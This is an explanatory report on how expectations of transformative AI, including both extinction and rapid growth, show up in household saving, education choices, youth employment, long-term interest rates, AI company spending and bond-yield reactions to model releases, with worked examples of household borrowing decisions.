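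Many Americans have little saved to begin with. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of adults had put aside enough for three months of expenses, and fewer than half could have paid a $2,000 bill from savings.

### What people say on forums

On November 18, 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked members of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, whether any of them had stopped saving, cut their working hours or rushed through a bucket list. The first two people to reply to the post, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, both argued against saving less. One said that people who fear a permanent underclass should try to stay out of it. The other had become more careful with money, and pointed out that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, when they would have their whole life ahead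 of them.

Older threads contain a wider range of answers. One person, whose timeline shortened by about twenty years in a few months, sought counselling and took antidepressants. They still save for retirement but spend more freely and throw more parties. A researcher who works on detecting pathogens expects serious changes within two to five years and plans for them at work, but still saves for retirement and used historical prices to decide whether to buy solar panels. One contributor to *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, which proposed the X% rule, plans to buy shares in AI companies as a hedge against automation.

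These people chose to answer, so their posts can show the reasons behind people's choices but not how common each choice is. People who have emptied a retirement account may not want to admit it, and those who have never thought about AI won't open the thread. AI researchers who post about their pensions may also differ from colleagues who don't, and none of the surveys below samples AI researchers separately.

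### Surveys of workers

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. But 40% of users and 53% of non-users put the chance below 5%, while a tenth of users put it above 50%. A fairly small group of very worried people therefore raises the average.

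A 20% chance over two years is about 11% a year, which would justify a lot of saving if it meant losing all future wages. But the question was only about the worker's current job, and someone who expects to find another needs enough savings for a few months rather than decades. People may also overstate a risk when an interviewer names it. In a separate survey that Hartley and colleagues cite, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% over one year, or about 24% over two. If both estimates were right, AI would account for nearly all of the expected job losses, which is implausible.

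*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on saving. It uses a nationally representative survey of about 1,300 American household heads, conducted in December 2024 and December 2025. Among those with jobs, 11% expected to save a lower share of their earnings in the coming year in the 2024 survey, and 21% did in the 2025 survey.

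Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save less, after the researchers controlled for income, age, recent saving and other characteristics. The theory of precautionary saving predicts the opposite. The table compares each group with workers in 2024 who weren't worried.

| How much likelier to expect a lower saving rate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
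| Not worried about losing job to AI | Comparison group | 10 points |
| Worried about losing job to AI | About 15 points | About 15 points |

So worry about AI made a difference of about 15 points in 2024 but only about 5 in 2025, when many people who weren't worried also expected to save less. Higher prices seem to be one reason. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than a year earlier expected to save less, compared with 11% of other workers.

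The result doesn't show that worried workers see no point in saving, since those who expect a layoff may simply expect to have less pay to save from. The question also recorded only plans to save less, so a worried worker who planned to save twice as much gave the same answer as one who planned no change. If worry led some people to plan to save more and others to plan to save less, the survey would count only those planning to save less.

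The sample also included few worried workers. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, based on the same two waves, puts their share at 5% in 2024 and just over 10% in 2025. Each wave had about 1,300 household heads, some without jobs, so those shares amount to at most about 65 people in 2024 and 140 in 2025.

Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, in *Threats of AI?*, find the opposite in Luxembourg, where workers who see more risk from AI and other new technology pay more into voluntary pensions. The effect comes mainly from people in types of work that are usually less secure. To test whether the fear causes the saving, they use instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that changes people's fear but affects their saving in no other way, and researchers can rarely be sure they have found one.

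Pension contributions are actual saving rather than a forecast of next year's saving, but workers could be moving money from another account to get a tax break. Luxembourg's workers may also have more money to spare than the Americans who were struggling with prices. The Luxembourg result fits a broader pattern in the euro area. *Consumption and saving amid uncertainty* (Dimou, Dossche and colleagues, 2026) finds that households there that are more uncertain about the economy spend less and save more, though the study isn't about AI.

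None of these surveys measures a household's total saving alongside its beliefs about AI, and none asks about extinction or abundance.

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, ran a survey experiment in 2024 with 4,144 full-time employees in the United States and Japan. They told one randomly chosen group that AI could replace 14% of jobs and another that it could replace 47%, and people in both countries revised their own estimates. In Japan, those who came to expect more job losses also became more willing to use AI at work. Their counterparts in the United States expected weaker demand for workers but became no more willing to use AI or learn about it. The survey covered the economy, pay, skills and the use of AI, but not saving.

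In another experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Americans read in March 2024 that AI able to replace people in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to how much they worried about losing their jobs. People may accept an expert's figure for the whole economy without applying it to themselves. If so, a forecast that AI will arrive sooner wouldn't change their saving either.

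There is even less evidence on share ownership. *Beliefs about AI and Financial Markets* (2024) publicly registers an experiment that would tell some people about AI's benefits and others about its risks. The main outcomes include the returns people expect from shares, but people who expect higher returns won't necessarily buy more.

### Education

There is better evidence on what people say about education than on what they do. One in seven American parents say they have cut college savings because of AI, but some of them may have moved the money to an account that can pay for other things. The University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* describes a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, in which 30% feared losing their job to technology. Those who felt more at risk were more willing to retrain. Vita, a pension provider, reports that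 more than a third of young people are thinking about changing careers because of AI, compared with fewer than one in ten people over 50. Many of those considering a change will presumably stay in their current careers.

Enrolment figures record actual decisions, but AI could push them up or down. Fear that graduates' wage advantage will shrink discourages study, while a shortage of entry-level jobs encourages it by reducing the earnings students give up. These effects could offset each other, leaving total enrolment flat even if AI had changed thousands of decisions.

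Choice of subject is easier to interpret, because students on different courses give up similar amounts of pay while they study. A move from computing to nursing would suggest that students expected AI to harm programmers more than nurses. It wouldn't reveal much about students who expect AI to end all wages, since they have no financial reason to prefer either course.

University dropout numbers are also ambiguous because they can include both students who leave to join an AI company while it is still hiring and students who leave because they expect to die before their degree pays off. Only the second group has given up on investing in their future.

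### Young people's jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

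The 19% gap is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, the gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen by about 11%.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. An Irish government report described by Gizmodo found that employers had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people rather than cutting existing staff. According to a November 2026 article on Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant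 effect on American job postings or layoffs.

Some of these findings differ because the studies count different things. About a quarter of 22- to 25-year-olds turn 26 each year, so if employers hire fewer graduates and dismiss nobody, the number of workers in that age group soon drops. But if that group makes up 8% of an occupation, a 19% shortfall in it lowers the occupation's total employment by only 1.5%. A study of all workers could easily miss that, and a study of layoffs would not detect it because nobody was dismissed.

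The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the American one. A weak economy that hurt all young workers equally would not create a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. So either AI has affected the two countries differently, or something else hurt the exposed occupations in the United States. Studies reviewed by SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, find that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations weakened in the United States and Britain from 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, just after many software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

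Researchers also define exposure to AI in different ways. Brookings explains that some studies measure which tasks AI could do, while others measure how much people use it, and that employers may not yet use AI for work it could do. Researchers can't rely on employers' explanations either, because some companies blame AI for redundancies that have other causes, according to the French Treasury.

A larger effect may still come. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 French firms were surveyed in early 2026, and that firms expect AI to moderately reduce their employment over the next three years.

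A family can learn little from this evidence about the lifetime return to a degree. Suppose a fifth of graduates earned no premium in their first five years of work. At 3% interest, the degree in the earlier example would still be worth about $372,000, down from $394,000. If those graduates had no earnings at all in those years, it would be worth about $333,000. The schooling rule depends much more on whether the premium lasts for the following 35 years, but the data cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release.

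The studies also compare occupations, but a family has to compare having a degree with not having one. AI may make first jobs scarcer for school leavers too.

### Why people's saving may not match their beliefs

Some forum members think extinction is likely but still pay into a pension. Many workers expect AI to disrupt their industry but don't plan to save more. There are several possible explanations for this behavior, and they lead to different predictions.

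**Doubt** explains the general public's behavior better than the forum members'. In the Boston Fed's survey, 60% of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry, but only about 10% worried about losing their own job. These answers can be consistent. If an industry is going to lay off a tenth of its workers, all of them can correctly expect layoffs while most correctly expect to keep their jobs.

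If doubt is the reason, people should react more once they have seen what AI can do. Fear of losing one's job does seem to grow with AI use. Hartley and colleagues found that ten more hours of AI use a week went with a 3.2-point higher perceived chance of job loss, even among people in similar occupations. TU Darmstadt's *Those who understand AI better are more afraid of losing their jobs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of more than 2,000 people. But among worried workers over 45 in the Boston survey, those who used AI at work were less likely than those who didn't to expect to save less, perhaps because the AI users had more money.

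Lack of money is the best explanation for the American results. A household that spends all its pay can't start saving as a precaution when it becomes afraid. Workers with higher incomes were less likely to expect their saving rate to fall. Some workers could afford less than the year before but weren't worried about AI, and they were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less, compared with people who had neither problem. For those with both problems, the gap was nearly twice as large.

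Hedging could explain why people with strong beliefs about AI carry on as before. The risk of losing their jobs to AI is a reason to save more, while the risk of extinction is a reason to save less. These effects can cancel out, so an unchanged saving rate doesn't prove that people doubt their own forecasts. Hedging should be easier to see in what they own, since someone who fears losing their job to AI has a reason to buy AI shares even if they save no more than before.

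Even a convinced pessimist has a reason to contribute to a retirement account with an employer match, because a match they can keep may be worth more than the early-withdrawal penalty. Contributions up to the match limit are therefore weak evidence of when someone expects transformative AI. Contributions above the limit are stronger evidence, although tax breaks encourage those too.

Habit is a plausible explanation because payroll deductions continue until somebody stops them. If it is correct, people will change their saving when they have to make a new decision, such as when they start a new job. The pathogen researcher's purchase of solar panels doesn't quite fit, because it was a new decision and the researcher still relied on historical prices. The researcher seems instead to use a forecast at work but not in decisions at home.

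Social norms may also matter, since someone who stops saving may have to explain it to a spouse or worried parents. Even on LessWrong, where many people expect transformative AI soon, both early replies discouraged stopping. If people are hiding that they save less, their bank records should show less saving than their posts suggest.

Pension records could help separate these explanations if researchers followed the same people as they came to expect transformative AI sooner. If people contribute out of habit, they would change nothing until they started a new job. If they contribute to get the employer match, they would cut contributions only down to the match limit. If they are hedging, they might contribute as much as before but move the money into different assets.

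## What the level of long-term interest rates implies

Bond prices depend on what people have done with their money, rather than what they tell surveys they will do. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them. Either way, investors would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Rates were low, so either investors did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years or they were badly wrong.

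The argument concerns rates over ten years or more. Over shorter periods, a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation also slows the economy, so high rates can coincide with low growth. Once prices and wages have adjusted, faster growth should come with higher rates.

### From one household's plan to everyone's

A household that faces a hazard h of extinction plans for its spending to grow by (r − ρ − h)/γ a year, taking the interest rate r as given. A whole population can't do that. If everyone tries to spend more this year, there are no more goods to buy than before, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to wait. Total spending still grows about as fast as the economy, at a rate g, and the household's rule turns into a rule for the interest rate:

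r = ρ + h + γg

Without h, this is the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg. Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in ρ. In their benchmark, ρ is 1% and γ is 1, so growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Real rates in the 2023 post's data never exceeded 5%.

The 31% figure applies when everyone knows that the economy will grow by 30% a year. If investors only think it might, the effect is much smaller. The table applies the same benchmark to a thirty-year bond, assuming that the economy grows by 1% a year until AI arrives and that all investors share the forecast.

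| Shared forecast of AI's arrival | Thirty-year real rate if AI causes extinction | Thirty-year real rate if AI brings 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% chance within 30 years | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 50% chance within 24 years | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 50% chance within 5 years | 15.9% | 13.3% |

Even on the shortest timeline, the prospect of 30% growth raises the rate only to 13.3%, not to 31%. A bond is worth most to its owner if AI comes late, because the owner is then still fairly poor. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after thirty years is only 1.6%, but that case accounts for nearly half of the bond's value today.

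The table also shows that a modest risk would have little effect on the bond market. If every investor gave extinction a 10% chance over the next thirty years, the rate would rise by less than half a percentage point.

### Do interest rates follow growth forecasts?

The November 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues tests whether real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth, as the theory predicts. It uses surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, who predict growth and inflation over the next ten years, and compares their growth forecasts with real rates measured in two ways. For fourteen countries, it uses the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which are already real rates because the bonds' payments rise with prices. For the larger group of countries, it subtracts forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. In both cases it also subtracts an estimate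 of the risk that the government won't pay.

The table shows how much higher the real rate was for each extra percentage point of forecast consumption growth. The ranges come from the draft's standard errors.

| Comparison | Rise in real rate | 95% range | Observations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-linked bonds, levels | 0.65 points | 0.51 to 0.79 | 396 | 27% |
| Inflation-linked bonds, changes over five years | 0.63 points | 0.36 to 0.90 | 183 | 10% |
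| Ordinary bonds, levels | 0.19 points | 0.11 to 0.27 | 1,704 | 1% |
| Ordinary bonds, changes over five years | 0.82 points | 0.41 to 1.23 | 890 | 8% |

Comparing changes is more informative than comparing levels, because a country can have high rates for lasting reasons unrelated to growth. Across all the comparisons of changes, including those that use GDP forecasts, the real rate rises by an average of about half a point for each one-point rise in expected growth. In theory this number equals γ, so the estimate suggests a γ below the benchmark's value of 1, though errors in measuring growth forecasts would also lower it. With the draft's average of 0.53, a rise in growth from 1% to 30% would take the real rate to about 17% instead of 31%.

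That calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Forecasts of ten-year growth usually move by a fraction of a point, and the draft excludes any that changed by more than half a point between surveys. Nobody has seen how bonds respond to a forecast of 30% growth. Growth forecasts also explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues reply that growth on the scale of transformative AI would outweigh the other influences on rates. That is fair if investors are confident that such growth is coming, but not if they give it a 10% chance.

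The draft's comparisons are correlations, and whatever makes forecasters optimistic might also raise rates directly. Chow and colleagues planned to test this with news of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without otherwise affecting bonds, but that part of the draft was unfinished. The abstract of a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher growth expectations cause higher rates. The newest version, from 2026, makes the same main claim as the 2023 version.

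The theory fits longer histories less well. *Why so low for so long?* (Borio, Disyatat and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 countries back to 1870. It found that rates sometimes moved as theories of saving and investment predict, especially in the last 30 years of the data, but not over the full period. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided instead with changes in how countries managed their money, such as the adoption of a new monetary system.

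Chow and colleagues distrust most long histories of real interest rates. Inflation-linked bonds are recent, so for earlier periods economists usually have to guess what inflation people expected, often from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have put expected American inflation at 3.7%, when forecasters expected 2.7%. That one-point error is larger than most of the effects in the table. But the inflation-linked data cover only two or three decades, in which ageing, trade and monetary policy all changed, so neither kind of evidence is strong.

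There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The search described in the 2023 post found essentially no studies linking the two, and the studies of Malawi and Huntington's disease concern only individuals.

### Where rates are now, and what moved them

At the end of 2022, thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds paid a real rate of 1.6%. By May 2026 the rate was 2.7%, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). If investors generally saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the rate would be far higher, at 13% to 16%. The bond market is therefore good evidence that few large investors hold this belief, or at least that few act on it.

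The level of long-term interest rates is much weaker evidence against longer timelines than against short ones. If everyone expected transformative AI in 24 years, the thirty-year rate in the benchmark would be 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points higher, and the actual rate has risen by about that much since March 2022, when it was still below zero. The rate also can't provide a reliable estimate of extinction risk, because nobody knows to within a percentage point what it would be without AI. The 0.7-point gap between the benchmark's 2% and today's 2.7% would imply a 19% chance of extinction within thirty years if it were due entirely to extinction risk.

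In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to explain the rise in the natural rate, r\*, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Four estimates of r\* based on the prices of inflation-linked bonds rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

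Government debt was an obvious possible cause of the rise in r*, because a government that borrows more competes with other borrowers for savings. Christensen and Rudebusch listed 52 occasions when investors learned something about future American deficits, such as an election result or an official estimate of what a bill would cost. The changes in r* over the three days around each occasion added up to 0.23 percentage points, about a fifth of the rise. Because they chose the occasions generously, they think the true share is probably no larger. The effect is also not statistically distinguishable from zero.

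News about AI doesn't explain the rise either, since rates fell on average around the release of new models. News from the Federal Reserve's meetings doesn't explain it, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. But investors may learn about debt and AI gradually rather than on particular days, and the data end before forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines in 2026.

Other forces push rates both up and down. Slower population growth has held them down for decades, and so have longer retirements, which people save more to fund. Rates might have risen because foreign governments and exporters want fewer Western assets, because inflation after the pandemic made lenders warier, or because countries are investing in cleaner energy.

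AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting abundance or extinction, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete for savings today. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise investment and has slightly increased his estimate of r*. But Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down prices, which would let the central bank keep rates lower. A household that sees real yields rise can't tell from the yield alone whether savers have changed their minds about the future or companies are borrowing more to build data centres.

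### What AI companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter looked for evidence of investors' beliefs in corporate spending instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022. The companies forecast about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Companies that spend this much must expect to profit from it, so the spending gives some idea of their managers' expectations.

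If a quarter of the companies' equipment wears out each year and they were only replacing what wore out in 2022, they owned about $620 billion worth that year. Their spending of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027 is enough to raise the stock to 2.7 times that level in the first year and then keep it there. In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment only if productivity in AI has risen by the same multiple.

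A jump of that size would by itself add about 5% to American output by 2030, because AI is still a small part of the economy. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another such jump in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump would bring the total gain to 20%, and two would bring it to 58%. The spending is evidence for only the first jump, while the later ones are based on industry forecasts and a deliberate assumption of maximum uncertainty.

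These are high expectations for growth, yet in the model they hardly raise the safe interest rate. If AI has come to dominate the economy and each year there is a 4% chance of a jump that raises everyone's spending by 93%, average growth rises by about 3.7 points. If that extra growth were certain, the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 would raise the interest rate by the same amount. Because the jump is uncertain, people still want safe savings in case it doesn't come, and the rate rises by only 2 points if risk aversion is 1 and half a point if it is 3. (The model separates risk aversion from the preference for smooth consumption, γ, which stays at 1.) The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3 points, so the prospect of AI matters more for shares than for bonds.

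The draft by Chow and colleagues contains a formula for the same effect. When growth is uncertain, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × variance of growth

With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, growth that is certain to be 1% implies an interest rate of 3%. Average growth of 5% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points implies the same rate. A low yield may therefore mean that investors expect ordinary growth, or that they expect fast growth but are very unsure of it.

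Faster growth would also make the US government's debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could lower its borrowing costs by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which would offset much of the half-point rise.

So low yields and enormous spending on data centres don't contradict each other. But AI companies may be building too much, as telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers soon needed. Each AI company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. The model leaves out extinction, so it can't show whether investors worry about it.

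In Maresca's earlier model, the race to own capital raised one-year rates to 10% or 16%. In a newer Maresca model, the safe rate instead falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Economists therefore disagree even on whether the prospect of AI-driven growth raises or lowers rates. They agree much more that the risk of extinction raises rates, as it does in every type of model that Chow and colleagues review.

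### Why bondholders may not act on a belief in AI

Growth may not reach the people who own bonds. Suppose every household faces the gamble described earlier, with its spending equally likely to rise fourteenfold or fall by half in ten years. Average spending would grow by about 22% a year, yet with ρ = 1% these households would accept a real rate of about −6% a year if γ = 2, or about 0.7% if γ = 1. New goods would also weaken the link between growth and rates if they kept extra money useful.

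Chow and colleagues reply in the 2023 post that people with more wealth have more influence on prices. If a small elite expects to become extremely rich, they argue, its members will want to borrow against that future wealth, which will push rates up. This argument works if the future winners already know who they are. An investor who owns shares in one AI company and fears that another will win may want safe bonds as much as anyone. Chow and colleagues also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting, but output could grow that fast for some time while the gains went mainly to owners of capital.

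Even if bond prices are wrong, it isn't obvious who would correct them. The 2023 post estimates that traders could easily have made $1 trillion in the American government bond market if investors were underestimating AI. A trader could borrow thirty-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less after rates rose. If the real rate rose from 2.7% to 4.5%, a bond with a single payment in thirty years would lose 41% of its price.

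But the trader profits only if other investors change their minds early enough for the money to be useful. If they change their minds a week before extinction, or never, the trader has paid for the bet for nothing. If they change their minds because everyone is already getting rich, the trader profits when the money is least needed. A fund manager's clients may also leave after a few years of losses. Someone who expects AI to matter soon can more easily make money by buying shares in chip companies, which does little to correct bond prices.

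People who took the bet in 2023 have done well so far. By May 2026, the rise in the real rate from 1.6% to 2.7% had cut the value of a single-payment thirty-year bond by roughly a fifth. Given what Christensen and Rudebusch found, however, the rate may have risen for a different reason than these people expected.

Households that spend more because they expect extinction can do so whether or not anyone else agrees with them, but they are too few to move interest rates much. If people who own 1% of all savings stopped saving, a tiny rise in rates could lead other savers to make up the difference. Many of the largest buyers of long-term bonds, such as pension funds and insurers, buy them to match payments they have promised, and may not think about AI. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why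 interest rates still don't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

Today's yields are a reason for households to be less confident in a very short timeline, but they don't rule one out. Bond investors have a lot of money at stake, but most have no special knowledge of AI, and those who do can't easily profit from that knowledge in the bond market.

### What a household should do about the difference

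A household can decide how much to spend by putting the current interest rate and its own hazard into the rule for planned spending, even if it doesn't know why rates are low.

A household with γ = 1 and ρ = 1% that sees a 50% chance of extinction within 24 years assumes a hazard of 2.9% a year. If everyone shared its fear, the benchmark rate would be 4.9%, and the household would plan for its spending to grow by 4.9 − 1 − 2.9 = 1% a year. It would plan for the same growth if nobody feared extinction and the rate were 2%, because the higher rate exactly offsets the fear. At the actual rate of 2.7%, it should plan for its spending to fall by 1.2% a year, which means spending more now.

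If the household has no savings, it would have to borrow. Suppose it earns $60,000 this year and will earn the same, after inflation, in ten years. It can borrow now and repay everything in ten years. For simplicity, the loan affects its spending only in those two years. The table shows how much it should borrow if it fears extinction but is sure to keep its wage if it survives.

| Real interest rate on the loan | 50% chance of extinction within 24 years | 50% chance within 5 years | Repayment on the larger loan |
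|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, as the government pays | $3,200 | $26,400 | $34,500 |
| 4%, like a mortgage | Nothing | $22,000 | $32,500 |
| 10%, like a personal loan | Nothing | $7,800 | $20,200 |
| 17%, like a credit card | Nothing | Nothing | – |

For a household with steady pay, borrowing is worthwhile only if the real interest rate is below ρ + h. For the 24-year timeline that limit is 3.9%, and few households can borrow at a rate that low. For the 5-year timeline it is 14.9%, so even someone with that forecast shouldn't run up credit card debt.

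A household that borrowed $22,000 at 4% would have to cut its spending to $27,500 in the year it repaid. If its forecast was right, the loan is as good for it as 12% more spending in both years. If there was never any risk of extinction, the loan is as bad for it as 19% less spending in both years. A household that strongly dislikes uneven spending, with γ = 3, should borrow only $8,400 even if it is sure of its forecast.

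The possibility that the household loses its wage matters even more. On the 5-year timeline, the household has a 25% chance of being alive to repay. Suppose this consists of a 15% chance that it still has its wage and a 10% chance that it has lost it to AI and has $20,000 of support instead. The amount it should borrow at 4% then falls from $22,000 to about $5,600. Bankruptcy might limit the damage, but the household could also lose its home or savings when it had no wage.

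Real loans are also less useful than the one in the example. Lenders don't accept a forecast of AI as security, and they rarely wait ten years to be repaid. An ordinary ten-year loan of $22,000 at 4% requires payments of about $2,700 a year from the start. The household thinks it has an even chance of surviving five years, and by then it would have paid $13,600.

A household with savings can bring consumption forward more cheaply by spending some of them than by borrowing. It gives up a safe real return of about 2.7% a year, but it has no new debt to repay if the world carries on. It would have less to live on if it lost its wage to AI, so the savings it can best afford to spend early are those beyond what it would need in that case.

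## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Investors' beliefs about AI are hard to infer from the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi look at how yields change around the days when AI companies release new models. If a release changes what investors expect of the future, the prices of long-term government bonds should change too, even though those bonds have no direct link to AI.

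### What happened around thirty releases

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on some US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond with a single payment in thirty years by about 3%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no lasting change.

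Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the falls. They drew 5,000 random sets of trading days, each with the same number of days in each year as the real releases, and measured the change in yields around those days. If 100 of the sets (2%) showed a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be 4%, because the test doubles the share to allow for rises as well as falls.

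This test assumes that companies were equally likely to release their models on any day of the same year. A second test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates in order and sliding the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. But it must leave out releases after July 7, 2025, so it uses fewer events.

Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including one of its robotic abilities. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table shows the p-values, adjusted for testing many bonds at once.

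| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with bad news | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The falls around good news are hard to explain by chance, at least over the shorter period. That doesn't prove investors reacted differently to bad news, since 13 releases may be too few to detect a modest effect. A more direct test ranks all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. Over the shorter period, the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. Over the longer period, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

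Oddly, yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases may have been good news in other ways. Around those 13 releases, forecasters on Metaculus raised the chance of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But that forecast was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all of the movement comes from the earliest releases.

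### From yields to beliefs

In standard theory, faster expected growth and a higher risk of extinction should both raise interest rates, so the theory does not easily explain why yields fall after good news about AI. Under that theory, the fall would mean that investors came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome.

Andrews and Farboodi use rates for lending that starts ten years from now, by which time AI might be affecting growth. (If a ten-year bond yields 2% and a twenty-year bond 2.5%, the implied rate for the second decade is about 3%.) These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. In the formula r = ρ + h + γg, this could reflect a 0.098-point fall in h, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, or a 0.049-point fall in g, expected yearly growth in consumption, since the study sets γ at 2. A mixture of the two would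 also fit.

Greater uncertainty about growth doesn't seem to explain the fall in rates. Errors in a long-run growth forecast compound, so more uncertainty would lower rates more at longer horizons. Instead, rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon beyond ten years.

The "extreme outcome" can be either extinction or unlimited abundance, because bonds, like any other savings, would be useless in both. Bond prices would be the same whether investors expected a 1% yearly chance of extinction or a 1% yearly chance of unlimited abundance. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi therefore conclude that asset prices can't show whether investors expect "bliss" or "doom".

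Comparing bond prices can show whether changes in the chance of these outcomes fully explain the moves in yields. If one of these outcomes occurred, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay on the same day would both become worthless, so a change in that chance should move their prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones. The difference is only marginally significant, but it suggests that something else also changed, perhaps expected inflation.

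The estimates are also hard to believe when added up. Thirty releases would have cut expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. The chance could have fallen that far only if investors in 2022 saw at least even odds of extinction or unlimited abundance within 24 years. In Chow and colleagues' benchmark, that much fear of extinction would have put the thirty-year real rate at about 4.9%, but it was 1.6%. Investors would then have had to dismiss either outcome almost entirely during three years of rapid progress in AI. Their expectations may have risen again between releases, but Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

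### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simple model treats everyone as one household that shares in all growth. If AI makes some people richer and others poorer, bond yields depend on who buys the bonds.

In Maresca's 2026 model, many bond buyers are workers. As Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* reports, people who live on wages and can't invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They put their savings into safe assets, which pushes the model's safe rate down to near zero despite growth of 11%. For example, if bond buyers had ρ = 1% and γ = 1 and expected their own spending to shrink by 1% a year, they would accept a real rate of zero, however fast the whole economy was growing.

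According to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, the model's effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI quickly. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point is consistent with that. In Maresca's 2025 model, a race to own capital raises rates, which Maresca considers the opposite extreme of the possible outcomes.

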